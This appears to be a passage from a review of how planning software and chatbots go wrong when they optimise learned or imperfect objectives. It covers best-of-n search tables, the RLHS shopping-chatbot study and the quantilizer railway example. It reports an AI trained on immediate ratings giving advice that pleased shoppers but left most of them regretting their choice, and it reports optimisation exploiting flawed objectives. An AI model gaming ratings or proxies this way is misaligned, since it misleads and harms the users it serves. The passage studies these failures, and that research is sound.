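| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Best 16 | 1.97 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

Of these choices, averaging the best quarter is safest, and taking the single best plan could do serious harm. The researchers' rule gives a plan more weight the further its score is above a cut-off, and uses the weights with the largest guaranteed gain. If *σ* is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee an improvement, so the rule doesn't search.

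To estimate *σ*, a person picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs of the software's proposals. If the learned score agrees with only half of these choices, it is no better than chance and the search stops. Agreement on 75% implies a correlation of about 0.71 and allows some search.

When the rankings came from the true objective, the drawer opened in all 50 runs with either set of judgements, and the plate task also succeeded every time. With simulated judgements, these robots kept 86–94% of the copied behaviour's performance. So the rule prevented disasters, but on these tasks the robot would have done better without any search. The rule improved the hopping robot's performance, but in the window task it was too cautious to get the full benefit of search.

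A real planner would have to get the rankings from people. When the person who had supplied the original judgements also ranked the 100 pairs, the software relied too heavily on the score and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. That person and the model made the same mistakes, so checking one against the other didn't reveal them. With the other researcher's rankings, the software barely searched and opened the drawer in every run. Correcting for undecided pairs also brought the first person's rankings up to 10 successes out of 10.

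The guarantee also covers only the choice among plans at each moment, not everything that happens as the robot keeps replanning. All the tasks were simulated, and only two people supplied the human judgements for the drawer and plate tasks, so the 76% loss is possible but not necessarily typical.

### Better questions and gentler search

One remedy is to ask people for feedback after they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated one version's advice immediately and the other's only after learning whether the purchase met its needs. The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who had to buy a product that met a requirement, such as a television with a particular resolution.

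| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers initially liked both chatbots about equally, so immediate ratings would not have revealed which gave bad advice. Outcomes are harder to show for a clinic that doesn't exist yet. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can be good enough even when they contain errors, provided that the system being judged can't influence the simulation. Asking about outcomes also makes people less likely to confuse means with ends, and the theorem in *Expectation Alignment* gave a similar reason to describe results rather than methods. But asking about outcomes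 doesn't settle disagreements about which outcome is better.

Planners can also collect judgements on the plans the software would choose. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 simulated judgements to assess the robot's own attempts. Under hard search, the average score on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. When they also penalised plans on which five separately trained models disagreed, the average reached 975, above the copied behaviour's 898. Showing families successive draft schedules would be the equivalent for school hours. But people find it hard to judge plans that are nearly alike, and such plans become more common as the search approaches an optimum.

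A third option is to keep several possible objectives instead of settling on one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "partial identifiability" for cases in which several objectives fit the feedback equally well. For the driver who minded each difficult turn as much as 0.5 to 1 km of extra driving, a 10 km route with no such turns could be anywhere from half a kilometre worse to half a kilometre better than an 8.5 km route with two. A 9.1 km route with one turn is at most 100 metres worse than the better of those two, so the planner can choose it without knowing exactly how much the driver minds each turn.

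This works only if the true objective is among those the planner considers. Penalising disagreement among the five models helped with simulated judgements, but with human judgements the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs. Models trained on the same answers tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. If the planner instead considers every conceivable objective, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means no plan is safe.

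The remaining option is to optimise less hard. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An objective can match human values exactly for the other three settings and still rate the crash highest. Software that always picks the top-rated setting will then cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an objective that is right about 1,023 of them could fail in the same way. The example proves that a nearly correct objective can be disastrous, but not that such an error is likely.

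Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. If it picked from the top tenth of the 1,024 settings, the chance of a crash would fall from certainty to about 1%. That is still far too high for a railway, and the trains would usually run more slowly than under the best setting. When planners can name a disaster, forbidding it with a hard constraint is much safer, so random choice is more useful against failures nobody has foreseen.
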